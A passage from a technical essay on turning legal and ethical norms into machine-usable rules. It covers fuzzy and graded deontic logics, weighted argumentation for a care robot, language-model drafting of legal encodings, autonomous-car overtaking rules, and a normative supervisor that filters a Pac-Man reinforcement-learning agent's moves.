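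Rules that depend on their own conclusions cause a different problem. Blondeel and colleagues give the rule a ← (a + 1)/2, which moves *a* halfway to 1 each time a program applies it. Starting from 0, the program reaches 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but would need infinitely many steps to reach the answer, 1. An engineer might create such a loop by treating distress as a reason for alarm and alarm as a sign of distress. If each round added only 0.1, the score would still climb to 1, even for a calm user.

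### What the solvers can do

In 2011, Janssen and colleagues knew of no solver for programs with infinitely many truth values. Possibilistic programs were easier to solve because engineers could translate them into ordinary answer set programs and use existing solvers.

Alviano and Peñaloza's solver, FASP2SMT, translates a fuzzy program into arithmetic constraints and passes them to Z3, a general constraint solver. They compared it with FFASP, an earlier solver that searches only among fractions with a chosen denominator. The tests used two artificial puzzles: colouring the points of a network in contrasting shades of grey, and finding a route that visits each point once.

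FASP2SMT solved all 120 instances within the ten-minute limit. It averaged about two seconds on the route puzzles, while FFASP needed up to 203 seconds and failed on some of the largest. FFASP was faster on the colouring puzzle when the degrees were coarse, averaging 5 seconds against FASP2SMT's 94. These results show that fuzzy answer sets can be computed for moderately complex programs. However, the puzzles contain no norms, and their correct answers are defined mathematically, while a correct degree of duty has no such definition.

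### Attaching the degree to the norm

In the curtain program, a duty gets its degree from the conditions of a rule. Graded deontic logic attaches a degree to the norm itself. Dellunde and Godo (2008), in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, take a formula Φ of standard deontic logic and write

r → NΦ or r → PΦ

The first means that the norm Φ has a degree of preference of at least *r*, and the second that it has a probability of at least *r*. For example, 0.55 → N(O¬open) means that the norm "the curtains ought to stay closed" has a degree of preference of at least 0.55. Dellunde and Godo provide axioms for these logics and prove that the axioms are sound and complete, so they yield all and only the valid formulas.

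This makes the meaning of a degree more explicit than a bare 0.55 does, but it does not allow for exceptions, because the degrees are lower bounds. If the robot's theory implies that the norm has a preference of at least 1, adding a formula about distress cannot lower that bound to 0.55. The norms inside the brackets are also still written in standard deontic logic, so Chisholm's puzzle about the unreviewed budget still produces a contradiction.

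Researchers also want degrees for different reasons. *Deontic logic for obligations that vary in degrees* (Gustafsson, de Lima and Peterson, 2009) contrasts computer scientists, who want to mark some states of a system as forbidden to a certain degree, with philosophers who claim that moral obligations vary in degree. For the curtain robot, 0.55 could mean that the duty's condition is partly met, that the duty is only moderately important or that breaking it would be a moderate wrong. These degrees can differ for the same duty. Not restraining a patient who is able to refuse is a duty of the highest importance, but its condition, that the patient is able to refuse, may be only half true. If a system stores one number for all three degrees, its users cannot tell which one is low.

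Work on a logic that combines degrees of truth with exceptions is at an early stage. *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning* (Fermüller, 2025) introduces a new research project on it.

### Weighing arguments about a patient's refusal

Weighted argumentation keeps conflicting principles intact and assigns numbers to the facts. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a care robot whose patient refuses medication.

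An argument in their system is a derivation from rules, facts and assumptions. The assumptions are ethical principles, here "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently", and they can be defeated. One argument attacks another if it derives the contrary of an assumption the other uses. The patient's high risk supports giving her the medicine, which goes against her refusal and so attacks autonomy. Her refusal supports not giving it, which leaves her at risk and so attacks beneficence.

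Without weights, the system finds two stable solutions, one for each principle. The weighted version gives the risk a weight of 7 out of 10 and the refusal a weight of 9. An attack is as strong as the weakest fact behind it, so both attacks have weight 7. The operator can set an "inconsistency budget", which allows the system to ignore attacks up to that weight. A budget of 7 adds a third solution, in which both principles stand and the robot has support for both actions. Not giving the medicine has weight 9 and giving it has weight 7, so Baldi and colleagues say the system slightly recommends respecting the refusal. A person can override this recommendation.

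The principles are deliberately left unweighted, so that nobody has to declare autonomy worth more than beneficence in general. But comparing 9 with 7 still requires measuring the strength of a refusal and a risk of physical harm on a common scale. The comparison also decides the case without the arguments, since anyone could work out the result from the two inputs alone.

The recommendation is also sensitive to the inputs. Baldi and colleagues report that Dyoub and Lisi's fuzzy system assigns a 95% risk to a patient whose condition is 90% severe and whose mental capacity is 80% reduced. In the weighted example, Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 70% for a patient with the same two values. At 95%, giving the medicine would outweigh the refusal and the recommendation would reverse.

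For the curtain rule, this method would give a fourth answer. Privacy becomes an assumption that distress attacks with weight 45 out of 100. With a budget of 0, the attack succeeds, so even a slight exception defeats the duty completely. With a budget of 45, the system also produces a solution in which the duty holds. In the implemented version, ignoring several attacks uses only as much of the budget as ignoring the heaviest one.

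Baldi and colleagues implemented the method in clingo and published the code. They demonstrated it only on this dilemma, and left for later work a proof that the program matches their definitions and an analysis of how its running time grows.

### One graded logic or two stages

The argument for a single graded logic is strongest when several conditions narrowly miss their thresholds. Suppose the user is dressed to degree 0.7, just short of her threshold of 0.8, and highly distressed to degree 0.55, just short of 0.6. A two-stage system treats her as undressed and calm, and refuses to open the curtains. The fuzzy curtain program assigns degree 0.7 to the duty to open them and 0.3 to the duty to keep them closed. Many nurses would probably agree with the program. Ausín and Peña (2012) go further in *Soft Deontic Logic* and reject the assumption that nothing lies between complete truth and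 complete falsehood in reasoning about norms.

The same example also shows the danger of replacing a limit that the user chose. She set hers at 0.8, but the graded logic replaced it with 0.5. Her "dressed" degree of 0.7 is now enough by itself, so the program would open the curtains even if she were perfectly calm. A right that someone can rely on often needs a fixed boundary like hers, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

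Using two stages also makes mistakes easier to find, because people can check the distress score, the cut-off and the priorities separately. In a fuzzy answer set program, all three affect every degree of truth, and a faulty loop in the rules can produce a degree that looks like a borderline case.

Two stages therefore seem the better default for norms that require a yes-or-no action. Designers can recover much of the information lost at the cut-off by storing the score with the verdict and using it for responses that come in degrees. At a score of 0.45, for example, the defeasible rules would keep the curtains closed, and the score could determine how soon the robot calls a nurse.

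## Turning a whole legal or ethical text into rules

The rules so far were short enough to discuss line by line. A consumer code or a data protection law has hundreds of provisions that refer to each other, and they all have to go into one rule base that uses atoms consistently. People can encode such a text by hand, in a general logic or a programming language made for statutes, or have a language model draft the rules. They can also have a language model apply the text directly, without encoding it.

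### Encoding one clause by hand

The Australian telecommunications code that Horner and colleagues used lets a supplier close a complaint only with the customer's consent or if the supplier has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e) of the same section. Encoding this takes four steps:

1. Choose the atoms: *complaint*, *consent*, *close*, and one atom for compliance with each of the three clauses.
2. Identify the norms: a general prohibition on closing complaints and four exceptions.
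3. Build the if-then structure: complaint ⇒ [F] close for the prohibition, complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close for the first exception, and a similar rule for each of the others.
4. Set the priorities: each permission is superior to the prohibition.

A coder could defensibly encode even this clause in two ways. The clause forbids closing a complaint without consent, which is not quite the same as permitting closure whenever the customer consents. If a coder wrote that permission and another clause forbade closing a complaint that the supplier had not recorded, the two rules would conflict and somebody would have to rank them. Another coder might write no permissions and forbid closure only where there is neither consent nor compliance. That avoids the conflict, but the system then has to establish that consent is missing before it can forbid closure.

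In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) gave their coders written guidelines for turning legal text into rules. A definition such as "a sale is a contract" becomes a strict rule, which has no exceptions. A conditional sentence becomes a defeasible rule, and a punishment becomes a fallback after the compensation operator ⊗. An adjective stays with its noun, so "divorced spouse" becomes the single atom *divorced_spouse*.

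Horner and colleagues instructed language models to do the opposite with adjectives, writing *complaint* and *urgent* as two atoms instead of *urgentComplaint*. Either convention works if a team uses it consistently. If the team mixes them, a rule about complaints will not apply to an *urgentComplaint*, because the reasoner treats *complaint* and *urgentComplaint* as unrelated atoms.

One participant's encoding of the Italian law on homicide shows how easily a rule base goes wrong. The law sets a sentence of at least 21 years, or life if the killer used poison or planned the crime. Leaving out planning, the published rules are:

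- ⇒ [O] ¬death ⊗ basic_punishment
- basic_punishement ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years
- poisonous_means ⇒ [O] ¬death ⊗ life_imprisonment

The first two rules spell the punishment differently. Whether the coder or the paper introduced the error, a reasoner would treat the two spellings as different atoms and never derive the 21 years. The rules also omit the words "at least". A poisoner breaks both duties not to kill, so he incurs both the basic punishment and life imprisonment unless the coder adds a rule that makes one replace the other.

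The coder also has to encode the facts of a case, which can involve legal judgement. In the test case for this law, Mario buys arsenic and poisons the brother who has abused him for years. When encoding these facts, the coder added a rule that infers premeditation from the purchase and the poisoning, and so decided a question that a court might spend days on.

### What a page costs

Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only 4 to 5 pages a day and runs a serious risk of burnout. They call this figure anecdotal because it comes from people's experience in large encoding projects, but they say the experiment by Cristani and colleagues confirms it.

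That experiment timed 14 people who each encoded seven Italian legal texts of 673 to 2,344 characters. They averaged four seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest rate was 54 minutes a page. The paper gives the slowest as 3 hours 57 minutes, but its figure of 5.91 seconds per character works out to 2 hours 57 minutes.

Thirty people, 23 of them jurists, took the introductory workshop, and only these 14 completed the trial coding accurately. An organization that trains its own legal staff should therefore expect some of them to fail before it reaches four pages a day.

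Writing the rules is also a small part of the work. Cristani and colleagues estimate what it would take to encode the whole Italian Criminal Code, which has 435,939 characters, or about 242 pages:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Encoding the law | 485 |
| Finding test cases | 485 |
| Encoding the test cases | 1,455 |
| Running the tests | 388 |
| Total | 2,813 |

That is nearly 12 hours a page, so a tested rule base grows by about two-thirds of a page a day. The estimate assumes that time rises in proportion to length and excludes the time needed to settle differences between coders, which Cristani and colleagues consider very hard to predict.

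### How far coders disagree

Those differences are large. Horner and colleagues summarize an experiment, published by Witt and colleagues in 2024, in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. The coders then agreed on a common set of terms and wrote the rules again separately.

| Agreement on | Own terms | Agreed terms |
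|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | about 3% | 26–53% |

Requiring exact matches is a strict test, because two coders can give the same idea different names. But even when the coders used agreed terms, at best about half of their rules had the same meaning. Some of the remaining differences may be harmless, such as when one coder splits a provision that another keeps whole.

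This is compatible with the average error rate of only 6% that Cristani and colleagues found, because they counted errors in the verdicts that the encoded laws gave on test scenarios and did not compare one coder's rules with another's. Two rule bases can agree on every tested scenario and still differ on a new one. Cristani and colleagues acknowledge that the same participants encoded both the laws and the scenarios, which probably kept the rate low.

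There is also no correct encoding to compare the coders' work with. Horner and colleagues point out that in some legal systems only the courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and they interpret only the provisions that come up in disputes. A reference encoding of the other provisions is one of several informed readings.

Guido Governatori, a leading developer of defeasible deontic logic, co-authored all three studies. Their results therefore support each other less than results from separate research groups would, and may not carry over to other formalisms.

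### Catala

Catala, a programming language created mainly at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, is designed for laws that define a calculation, such as taxes and benefits. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in 2021. The programmer writes each piece of code directly under the paragraph of law it translates.

Section 121 of the US tax code is one of their examples. Someone who sells their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income, and a couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if they meet further conditions. In Catala, $250,000 is the base value and $500,000 is an exception to it. The program works out the limit like this:

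1. It checks every exception to the base value.
2. If exactly one exception applies, it uses that exception's value.
3. If none applies, it uses the base value, provided that the conditions for the base value hold.
4. If two or more apply and neither is an exception to the other, it stops with an error.

When two rules conflict and neither has priority, default logic can produce two extensions, and defeasible logic draws no conclusion. Catala instead stops and treats the conflict as a mistake that somebody has to fix, either by correcting a condition or by declaring one exception subordinate to the other. Stopping is sensible for a tax office, because a late assessment does less harm than an arbitrary one, but a care robot would need a safe action to fall back on. Automated testing can look for such conflicts before anyone uses the program.

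Lawyers and programmers write Catala code in pairs. The lawyer explains what a paragraph requires, the programmer encodes it, and the lawyer checks the code against the legal text beside it. Differences of interpretation still arise, but the programmer can settle them with the lawyer instead of alone.

Merigoux and his colleagues also encoded French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. Later work with Catala covered French housing benefits. These laws suit Catala because each is used to calculate an amount of money. Catala has no operators for obligation or permission, so it could calculate the compensation a customer is owed more naturally than it could represent a ban on closing her complaint.

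### Having a language model draft the rules

Horner and colleagues tested whether language models could take over the first draft, using 22 short passages from the complaint-handling section of the telecommunications code. Their results, published in August 2025, cover eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results describe an older generation.

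The best prompt contained three worked examples and told the model to choose the atoms, set up the if-then structure, identify the obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and then write the rules. A human coder follows the same steps but also sets priorities between rules. The researchers left that step out because the superiority relation, which expresses these priorities, rarely occurred in their data.

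They then asked six questions about the output:

1. Do the rules cover the whole passage?
2. Is each rule syntactically valid?
3. Does it match the meaning of the text?
4. Does it use the right deontic operator?
5. Are its premises appropriate?
6. Are its atoms clearly named and, where appropriate, reused?

The first question applies to the passage as a whole, the others to each rule. Once a rule fails one check, it counts as failing all the later ones. The score for a passage is

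S = m × the average, over its rules, of (checks 2 to 6 passed) / 5

where *m* is 1 if the rules cover the whole passage and 0.5 if they do not. If a model wrote four perfect permissions for closing a complaint but left out the prohibition, it would score 0.5. If it wrote a complete set in which one of five rules turned a permission into a duty, that rule would pass two checks and earn 0.4, so the passage would score (4 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.88. This looks like a good result for a rule base that orders a supplier to do something it is merely allowed to do. The researchers therefore also report a stricter score that counts only perfect passages.

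They also compared the output with an existing expert encoding, in which they counted 52 rules for these passages. The table shows how many generated rules had the same conclusion as an expert rule, and how many also had the same premises.

| Method | Rules generated | Same conclusion | Same premises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 |
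| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 30 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other passages | 45 | 41 | 36 |
| R1 chooses the atoms, GPT-4o writes the rules | 44 | 36 | 29 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o struck the best balance, since it fully matched as many expert rules as o3 but generated 12 fewer rules overall. Further rounds of training made it worse, a sign that it had begun to memorize its examples. The models tended to merge facts that needed separate rules when all the passages were in one prompt. Splitting the work between two models did not help either. The results changed little when a different model wrote the rules, so Horner and colleagues traced most of the errors to the choice of atoms.

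In this comparison, the models got every deontic operator right, and their mistakes were more often in the premises. With o3, for example, 8 of the 44 rules with the right conclusion had the wrong premises. A reviewer short of time should therefore check the premises first, at least for a text like this one.

No method recovered more than 36 of the 52 expert rules, or 69%. This is higher than the agreement among Witt's human coders, but the two studies used different laws and ways of counting, and the models had seen examples in the style of the expert encoding. Some good rules were also counted as errors. For example, a supplier has to explain its priorities to a customer who is unhappy with the timetable or who asks for urgent treatment. The expert encoding omits the request for urgent treatment, so rules that included it were marked wrong.

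### Why the drafted rules do not yet form a rule base

Most of these scores measure individual rules, but a reasoner needs rules that work together. The expert encoding used one atom, *resolvable15Days*, wherever the code mentions resolving a complaint within 15 days. The models used *resolveIn15Days* in one passage, *resolvedBy15Days* in another and *cannotResolveIn15Days* in a third. In total, o4-mini produced 96 atoms, compared with the experts' 69. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier atoms, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

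Cross-references failed in a similar way. For the clause on closing complaints, the models created suitable atoms for compliance with clauses (c), (d) and (e), but when they encoded those clauses, they wrote no rule that concluded any of the atoms. The encoding would therefore never permit a supplier that had complied with clause (c) to close the complaint, although each rule might look correct by itself.

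Because the priorities are missing, the prohibition and the permission also block each other when a customer consents to closing her complaint, like the two norms for the ambulance at the park. A system that required strong permission would then keep the complaint open despite her consent.

All three faults are in the links between rules, so making individual rules more accurate would not necessarily remove them. Horner and colleagues suggest adding one stage to merge similar atoms and another to resolve references. A person could also settle the vocabulary before drafting starts, a step that raised agreement among Witt's coders.

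### Adding agents that check the draft

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) puts more of its effort into checking. The source text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. For each article, one language-model agent drafts a rule, a scenario of 200 to 300 words that ends in a yes-or-no legal question, and the facts of that scenario. A conventional program then applies the rule to the facts and returns true or false.

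The rule is a tree of conditions and exceptions. In a simplified example, a person can have her data transferred to another service if she asks and the processing is automated and based on a contract or her consent. There is an exception if the transfer would harm other people's rights. If any exception holds, the rule fails, even if all the conditions are met. As in negation as failure, the program treats any fact missing from the scenario as not established.

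Four other agents each give the draft a score from 0 to 100. They check whether the scenario is realistic and relevant, whether the tree is well formed, whether the answer follows from the rule and the facts, and whether the rule is faithful to the law. The drafting agent revises the draft until the average score exceeds 70, and then people review it.

Averaging the scores is a weak way to filter out legal errors. A draft that scored 95 on each of the first three checks and 0 on legal faithfulness would still pass, because its average of 71.25 is above the threshold of 70. Nguyen and colleagues chose this threshold as a practical compromise and rely on human reviewers to catch the remaining errors. Fewer bad drafts would reach the reviewers if the legal check had its own minimum score.

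The human review found that the drafts were most reliable where a norm has explicit triggers and the scenario includes the decisive facts. Nguyen and colleagues list several kinds of norm that caused trouble, and the GDPR has clear examples of each:

- **Absolute rights.** If someone objects to the use of her data for direct marketing, the company has to stop. For some other uses, it may continue if it has compelling grounds. A model that attaches this exception to both cases makes an absolute right conditional.
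- **Narrow exceptions.** If a user's message archive also contains other people's private data, the exception in the simplified tree defeats her whole right to a transfer. A lawyer might conclude that the company should hand over everything else.
- **Duties breached by omission.** A company normally has to report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. The violation is something that did not happen, so the scenario may contain no sentence from which to extract it. If the program treats silence as proof that nobody sent a report, it may also accuse a company whose report the scenario simply did not mention.
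- **Procedures mistaken for conditions.** A company may check the identity of someone who asks to see her data. If a model encodes the check as a condition of the right, a person who has not yet shown her passport has no right of access at all.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to choices about what to represent rather than to errors of logic. The tree can be well formed and the answer can follow from it, so two of the four checking agents would find no error. The legal checker could catch the mistake, but it is also a language model and may misread the article in the same way as the drafter. This is a good reason to keep lawyers in the process and to have them compare the rule with the article, not just check the answer to the scenario.

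### A university's policies as data constraints

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) processed a larger text, the policies and procedures of the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. Its language-model pipeline found 443 rules in 1,663 sentences. The pipeline writes each rule as a deontic formula and then translates the formula into SHACL, a web standard for checking whether data satisfies constraints. It classified 86.9% of the rules correctly as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Translating through a formula worked for 79.2% of the rules, and the pipeline translated the rest directly from the sentence.

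To keep atoms consistent, they use a fixed list of terms for each field. The model first writes the formula in its own words, and the pipeline then replaces those words with terms from the list. On 15 rules from the GDPR, the number of exact matches with the intended terms rose from 1 to 11. Giving the model old atoms while it was still writing rules had not worked for Horner and colleagues, so separating the two tasks may help, although 15 rules are too few to be sure.

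The constraints can omit part of a norm. One published example is "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester." Its formula contains only a duty to pay the fee, and the constraint requires at least one payment on the student's record, so a student who paid once, two years ago, would satisfy it.

The pipeline's handling of exceptions is also incomplete. It recorded 12 cases in which one rule overrides another, but only as notes for a later program that can reason with exceptions. Until someone adds that program, an ordinary check could report a violation by a student even though the registrar had waived the requirement.

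The pipeline also transferred badly to 200 clauses from lease contracts. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score across the types of norm fell from 0.810 to 0.370, and its score for permissions was 0.038. Leases often grant permissions with the words "shall be entitled to", but the pipeline had learned to associate "shall" with obligations. Its perfect record on operators in the telecommunications code may therefore depend on that code's wording. A team that moves to a new kind of text should test a sample by hand first.

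### Letting a model apply the text directly

A language model can also read the law and the facts of a case and give an answer, so nobody has to encode the text at four pages a day. The model can apply an amendment as soon as somebody replaces the text, and it needs no common list of atoms because it can recognize "within 15 days" and "in no more than 15 days" as the same condition.

Long texts are difficult for this approach too. *DAR*, a 2026 paper on models that reason about duties and permissions, explains that the rules for a case such as an immigration appeal can be long and full of cross-references, so a model may fail to find the one it needs. The researchers therefore let models look up parts of the statutes as they worked, and tested them on difficult cases from the DeonticBench benchmark. This improved on earlier results, but not for every model. Weaker models often did worse on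 numerical tasks while using far more computation.

Cross-references thus cause errors with or without encoding, but encoding makes the errors consistent. If an encoded rule lacks its link to clause (c), every affected supplier gets the same wrong answer, and one correction fixes every case. A model that rereads the statute for each case may find clause (c) in one and miss it in the next. Encoding with a model can also produce varying results. Horner and colleagues got different rules from the same prompt, even with settings meant to prevent this. But this variation arises before anyone uses the rule base, so a reviewer can choose one version and keep it.

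A rule base lists which exceptions take priority over which general rules, so a lawyer can dispute those priorities. A model that applies the text directly decides case by case whether an exception outweighs the general rule, and its written explanation may not reliably describe how it reached its answer.

Encoding therefore seems worth the effort for norms that apply to many people or to an unattended machine, with a language model writing the first draft and a lawyer checking it. Having a model apply the text directly is easier to justify where the text changes often, mistakes do little harm, and a person reads each answer. A team can also use direct application to check an encoding, by giving the same scenarios to the rule base and to a model reading the statute, then sending the cases where the results differ to a lawyer.

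## Connecting the rules to what a system perceives and does

An encoded rule tests whether atoms are true and yields duties, but a machine such as a self-driving car measures distances and speeds and controls brakes and a steering wheel. One program therefore has to decide from the measurements which atoms are true, and another has to turn the resulting duties into actions. A study of overtaking in Queensland shows how the first kind of program works, and experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man show how the second does.

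### Deciding whether an atom is true

*Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) encodes the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic. Under one rule, if a vehicle displaying a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign is turning right and signalling, a driver must not overtake it on the right unless it is safe to do so.

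In their main example, a simulated self-driving car takes 13.5 seconds to overtake a long truck that has this sign and is signalling a right turn. Five of the traffic rules apply, and the researchers derived 38 atoms from them. The driving simulator supplies new readings every 0.05 seconds, so the manoeuvre has 270 separate moments. At each one, the system works like this:

1. The readings go into a database about the car's behaviour and its surroundings.
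2. For each atom, the system runs one or more database queries, which the researchers wrote by hand.
3. A test on the results decides whether the atom is true.
4. A reasoner called Turnip applies the traffic rules to the true atoms and returns a prohibition or a permission.

Some atoms need only a simple test. To decide whether a vehicle is in the centre of the road, the system looks up the number of lanes and the vehicle's lane. The atom is true if

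lane ≥ ⌊number of lanes / lane⌋ and lane < number of lanes

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the middle lane of three, 2 ≥ 1 and 2 < 3, so the vehicle is in the centre.

The formula fails on other roads. On a two-lane road, lane 1 fails the first condition and lane 2 fails the second, so no vehicle can be in the centre. The part of the overtaking rule that covers vehicles making a U-turn from the centre of the road could therefore never apply there. On a six-lane road, lanes 3, 4 and 5 count as the centre but lane 2 does not. Another test classifies a road as multi-lane if the vehicle's lane number is greater than 1. Taken literally, a car in lane 1 of a three-lane road is not on a multi-lane road. A lawyer could compare the encoded rules with the statute line by line and miss these mistakes, because they are in the queries.

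Vague atoms need more calculation. Whether the car can safely overtake within a marked lane depends on whether it is at a safe distance and can safely change lanes, and the researchers took methods for calculating both from traffic research. Defeasible deontic logic handles the exceptions in the rules, but the queries settle the vague terms, although the researchers present the logic as a way to handle both. The queries set a fixed threshold for each vague term, so the legal meaning of "safe" depends on a formula that does not appear in the rules. A membership function could grade the distance instead, but the car would still have to either overtake or stay behind.

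A single atom can determine whether Turnip returns a prohibition or a permission. At one moment in the example, the true atoms indicate that the truck is turning right and signalling, and that the car can safely overtake it. None indicates that the car has a clear view of approaching traffic, so Turnip returns a prohibition on overtaking. When the researchers add the clear-view atom and change nothing else, it returns a permission.

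As with the curtain robot, the effect of a missing reading depends on the atom. A car that cannot confirm a clear view stays behind the truck, but if its camera misses the truck's indicator, the car does not apply the ban on overtaking a turning vehicle.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) discusses the Queensland system and aims for a simpler implementation that separates knowledge gathering from evaluation. That separation should make a faulty lane test easier to find and replace, but somebody still has to decide what counts as safe.

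### What agreement with drivers shows

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared the system's verdicts with those of 32 licensed drivers, 8 of whom were driving instructors. They simulated 40 manoeuvres, five for each of eight scenarios. The participants watched videos, judged whether each manoeuvre was legal, and gave a reason if they thought it was not. Ten people judged each manoeuvre.

In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clear cases and three were borderline. In the clear cases, the participants agreed with the system on whether a manoeuvre was legal 84% of the time and on the reason 86% of the time. In the borderline cases, both figures were about 59%. The researchers had expected agreement to approach 100% in clear cases and 50% in borderline ones, so they consider the method promising.

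The 59% figure is weak evidence because the researchers placed the borderline cases near the system's own thresholds. For example, if the system calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a borderline manoeuvre had a gap of 9 or 11 metres and a clear one had a gap of 1 or 20.

Suppose drivers also consider 10 metres the minimum safe gap but cannot tell 9 metres from 11 on a screen. They have to guess, so they agree with the system about half the time. Now suppose they all consider 15 metres the minimum. They reject both borderline gaps while the system rejects only the shorter one, so agreement is again 50%. Here, though, the system would allow every gap between 10 and 15 metres when every driver considers those gaps unsafe. The clear cases would not reveal the problem either, since everyone rejects 1 metre and accepts 20.

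An agreement rate near 50% therefore cannot show whether a threshold is in the right place. A better experiment would increase the gap in small steps, find the distance at which most drivers change their verdict, and compare that distance with the system's threshold.

The 84% is more useful because it indicates that the rules and their exceptions usually give the verdict drivers expect when distances are not in doubt. Still, the participants and the system disagreed in about one in six judgements, even though these manoeuvres were chosen to be clear. It is hard to know which was wrong, because the participants understood the traffic rules differently and some details were hard to see on video.

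The system did not run in real time, and the researchers did not measure its speed. A car that took readings at the simulator's rate would need 20 verdicts a second.

### What else traffic law demands

In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, Prakken (2017) used Dutch traffic law to examine why traffic rules are hard to automate. He considered exceptions, conflicts between rules, open texture, vagueness, rule changes, and the need for common-sense knowledge. He then evaluated three approaches to designing a law-abiding car and asked how far models of nonmonotonic reasoning, argumentation, and reasoning from past cases would help.

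The Queensland system covers only part of Prakken's list. It handles exceptions and replaces vague terms with thresholds. Open texture remains a problem, because no query can settle a case like the toy car in the park. The system also lacks common sense. A driver following a truck whose indicator has been flashing for several kilometres will guess that somebody forgot to switch it off, but in the system the atom for signalling is still true. When the rules change, the new text may need atoms that nobody has written a query for.

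Another difficulty is that the Queensland system gives a separate verdict for each moment, while overtaking takes several seconds. The view may be clear when a car pulls out to pass a truck, but a bend may then hide the oncoming lane while the car is beside the truck. The verdict changes to a prohibition on overtaking, but by then it is too late for the car to comply by staying behind.

Temporal logic can express rules about a sequence of moments, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Bhuiyan and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Rizaldi and colleagues that uses a temporal logic to monitor whether a car complies with traffic rules. A monitor can detect that a car has broken a rule, but another component has to choose what the car does next.

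### Filtering an agent's actions

Many machines learn to act through reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, discovers by trial and error which actions earn the most points over time. The result is a policy, which selects an action for each situation. If breaking a norm earns points, the agent will learn to break it.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues proposed a filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. They tested it on a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts that move at random. The agent gets 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for finishing them all, and it loses if a ghost catches it. After eating one of the two power pellets, it can eat the frightened ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts, so an agent that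 complies forgoes up to 800 points.

The norm is about eating, but the agent can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. The supervisor connects the norm to these actions with constitutive norms, which specify that one thing counts as another. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a medical file that nobody may open because opening it counts as violating a patient's privacy. A program with the ban on privacy violations but without this constitutive norm would not treat opening the file as a violation.

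Before each move, the supervisor goes through four steps:

1. It receives the positions of the agent and the ghosts, whether each ghost is frightened, and the moves that the walls allow.
2. It writes these as facts and generates the constitutive norms for this position. If the agent is at (2, 3) and a frightened ghost is at (2, 5), both could enter (2, 4), so going north counts as eating the ghost.
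3. SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, derives which moves are forbidden or obligatory. Here the ban on eating ghosts yields a ban on going north.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest.

The agent cannot know where a ghost will go, so the norms rule out any move that might end in eating it.

### When every action breaks a norm

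If the agent is in a narrow passage with a frightened ghost close by on each side, every move is forbidden. Even standing still may break the norm, because a ghost could walk into the agent. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each possible move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, runs SPINdle again and calculates

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The policy chooses among the moves with the highest score.

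This method can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, added a norm that if the agent eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They applied it to a recorded position where every available action broke the vegan norm. Moving east or west also broke the new norm, so the supervisor recommended only stopping.

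However, counting broken rules is a crude way to compare evils. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between hitting a pedestrian, which breaks one rule, and breaking two minor rules about noise and lane markings. All else being equal, hitting the pedestrian gets the better score. The result also depends on how the engineer writes the rules, since a norm split into two rules can count twice. A norm base with more than one serious norm would need a weight for each rule.

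### Results in Pac-Man

In the 2021 tests, an agent trained to eat ghosts ate an average of 1.70 per game without the supervisor and none with it, over 100 games each. The 2022 paper repeated the comparison over 1,000 games and added a second agent that had learned to avoid all ghosts, frightened or not.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to eat ghosts | 1.74 | 90.9% | 1,607.6 |
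| The same, with supervisor | 0.043 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 |
| Trained to avoid ghosts | 0.067 | 90.5% | 1,208.1 |
| The same, with supervisor | 0.020 | 91.4% | 1,216.7 |

The filter removed nearly all the breaches without reducing the number of wins, and SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per move. But an agent that kept away from ghosts did almost as well without any norms, and adding the filter to that agent gave the best result. So how often a filtered agent breaks a norm depends partly on the situations its policy leads it into.

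The supervised ghost-eater lost its perfect record in the longer test, eating 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor saves a report of each breach, and these reports showed that two ghosts had almost always trapped the agent between them. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the vegan game has only one other position with no compliant move, a dead end with a ghost at its entrance.

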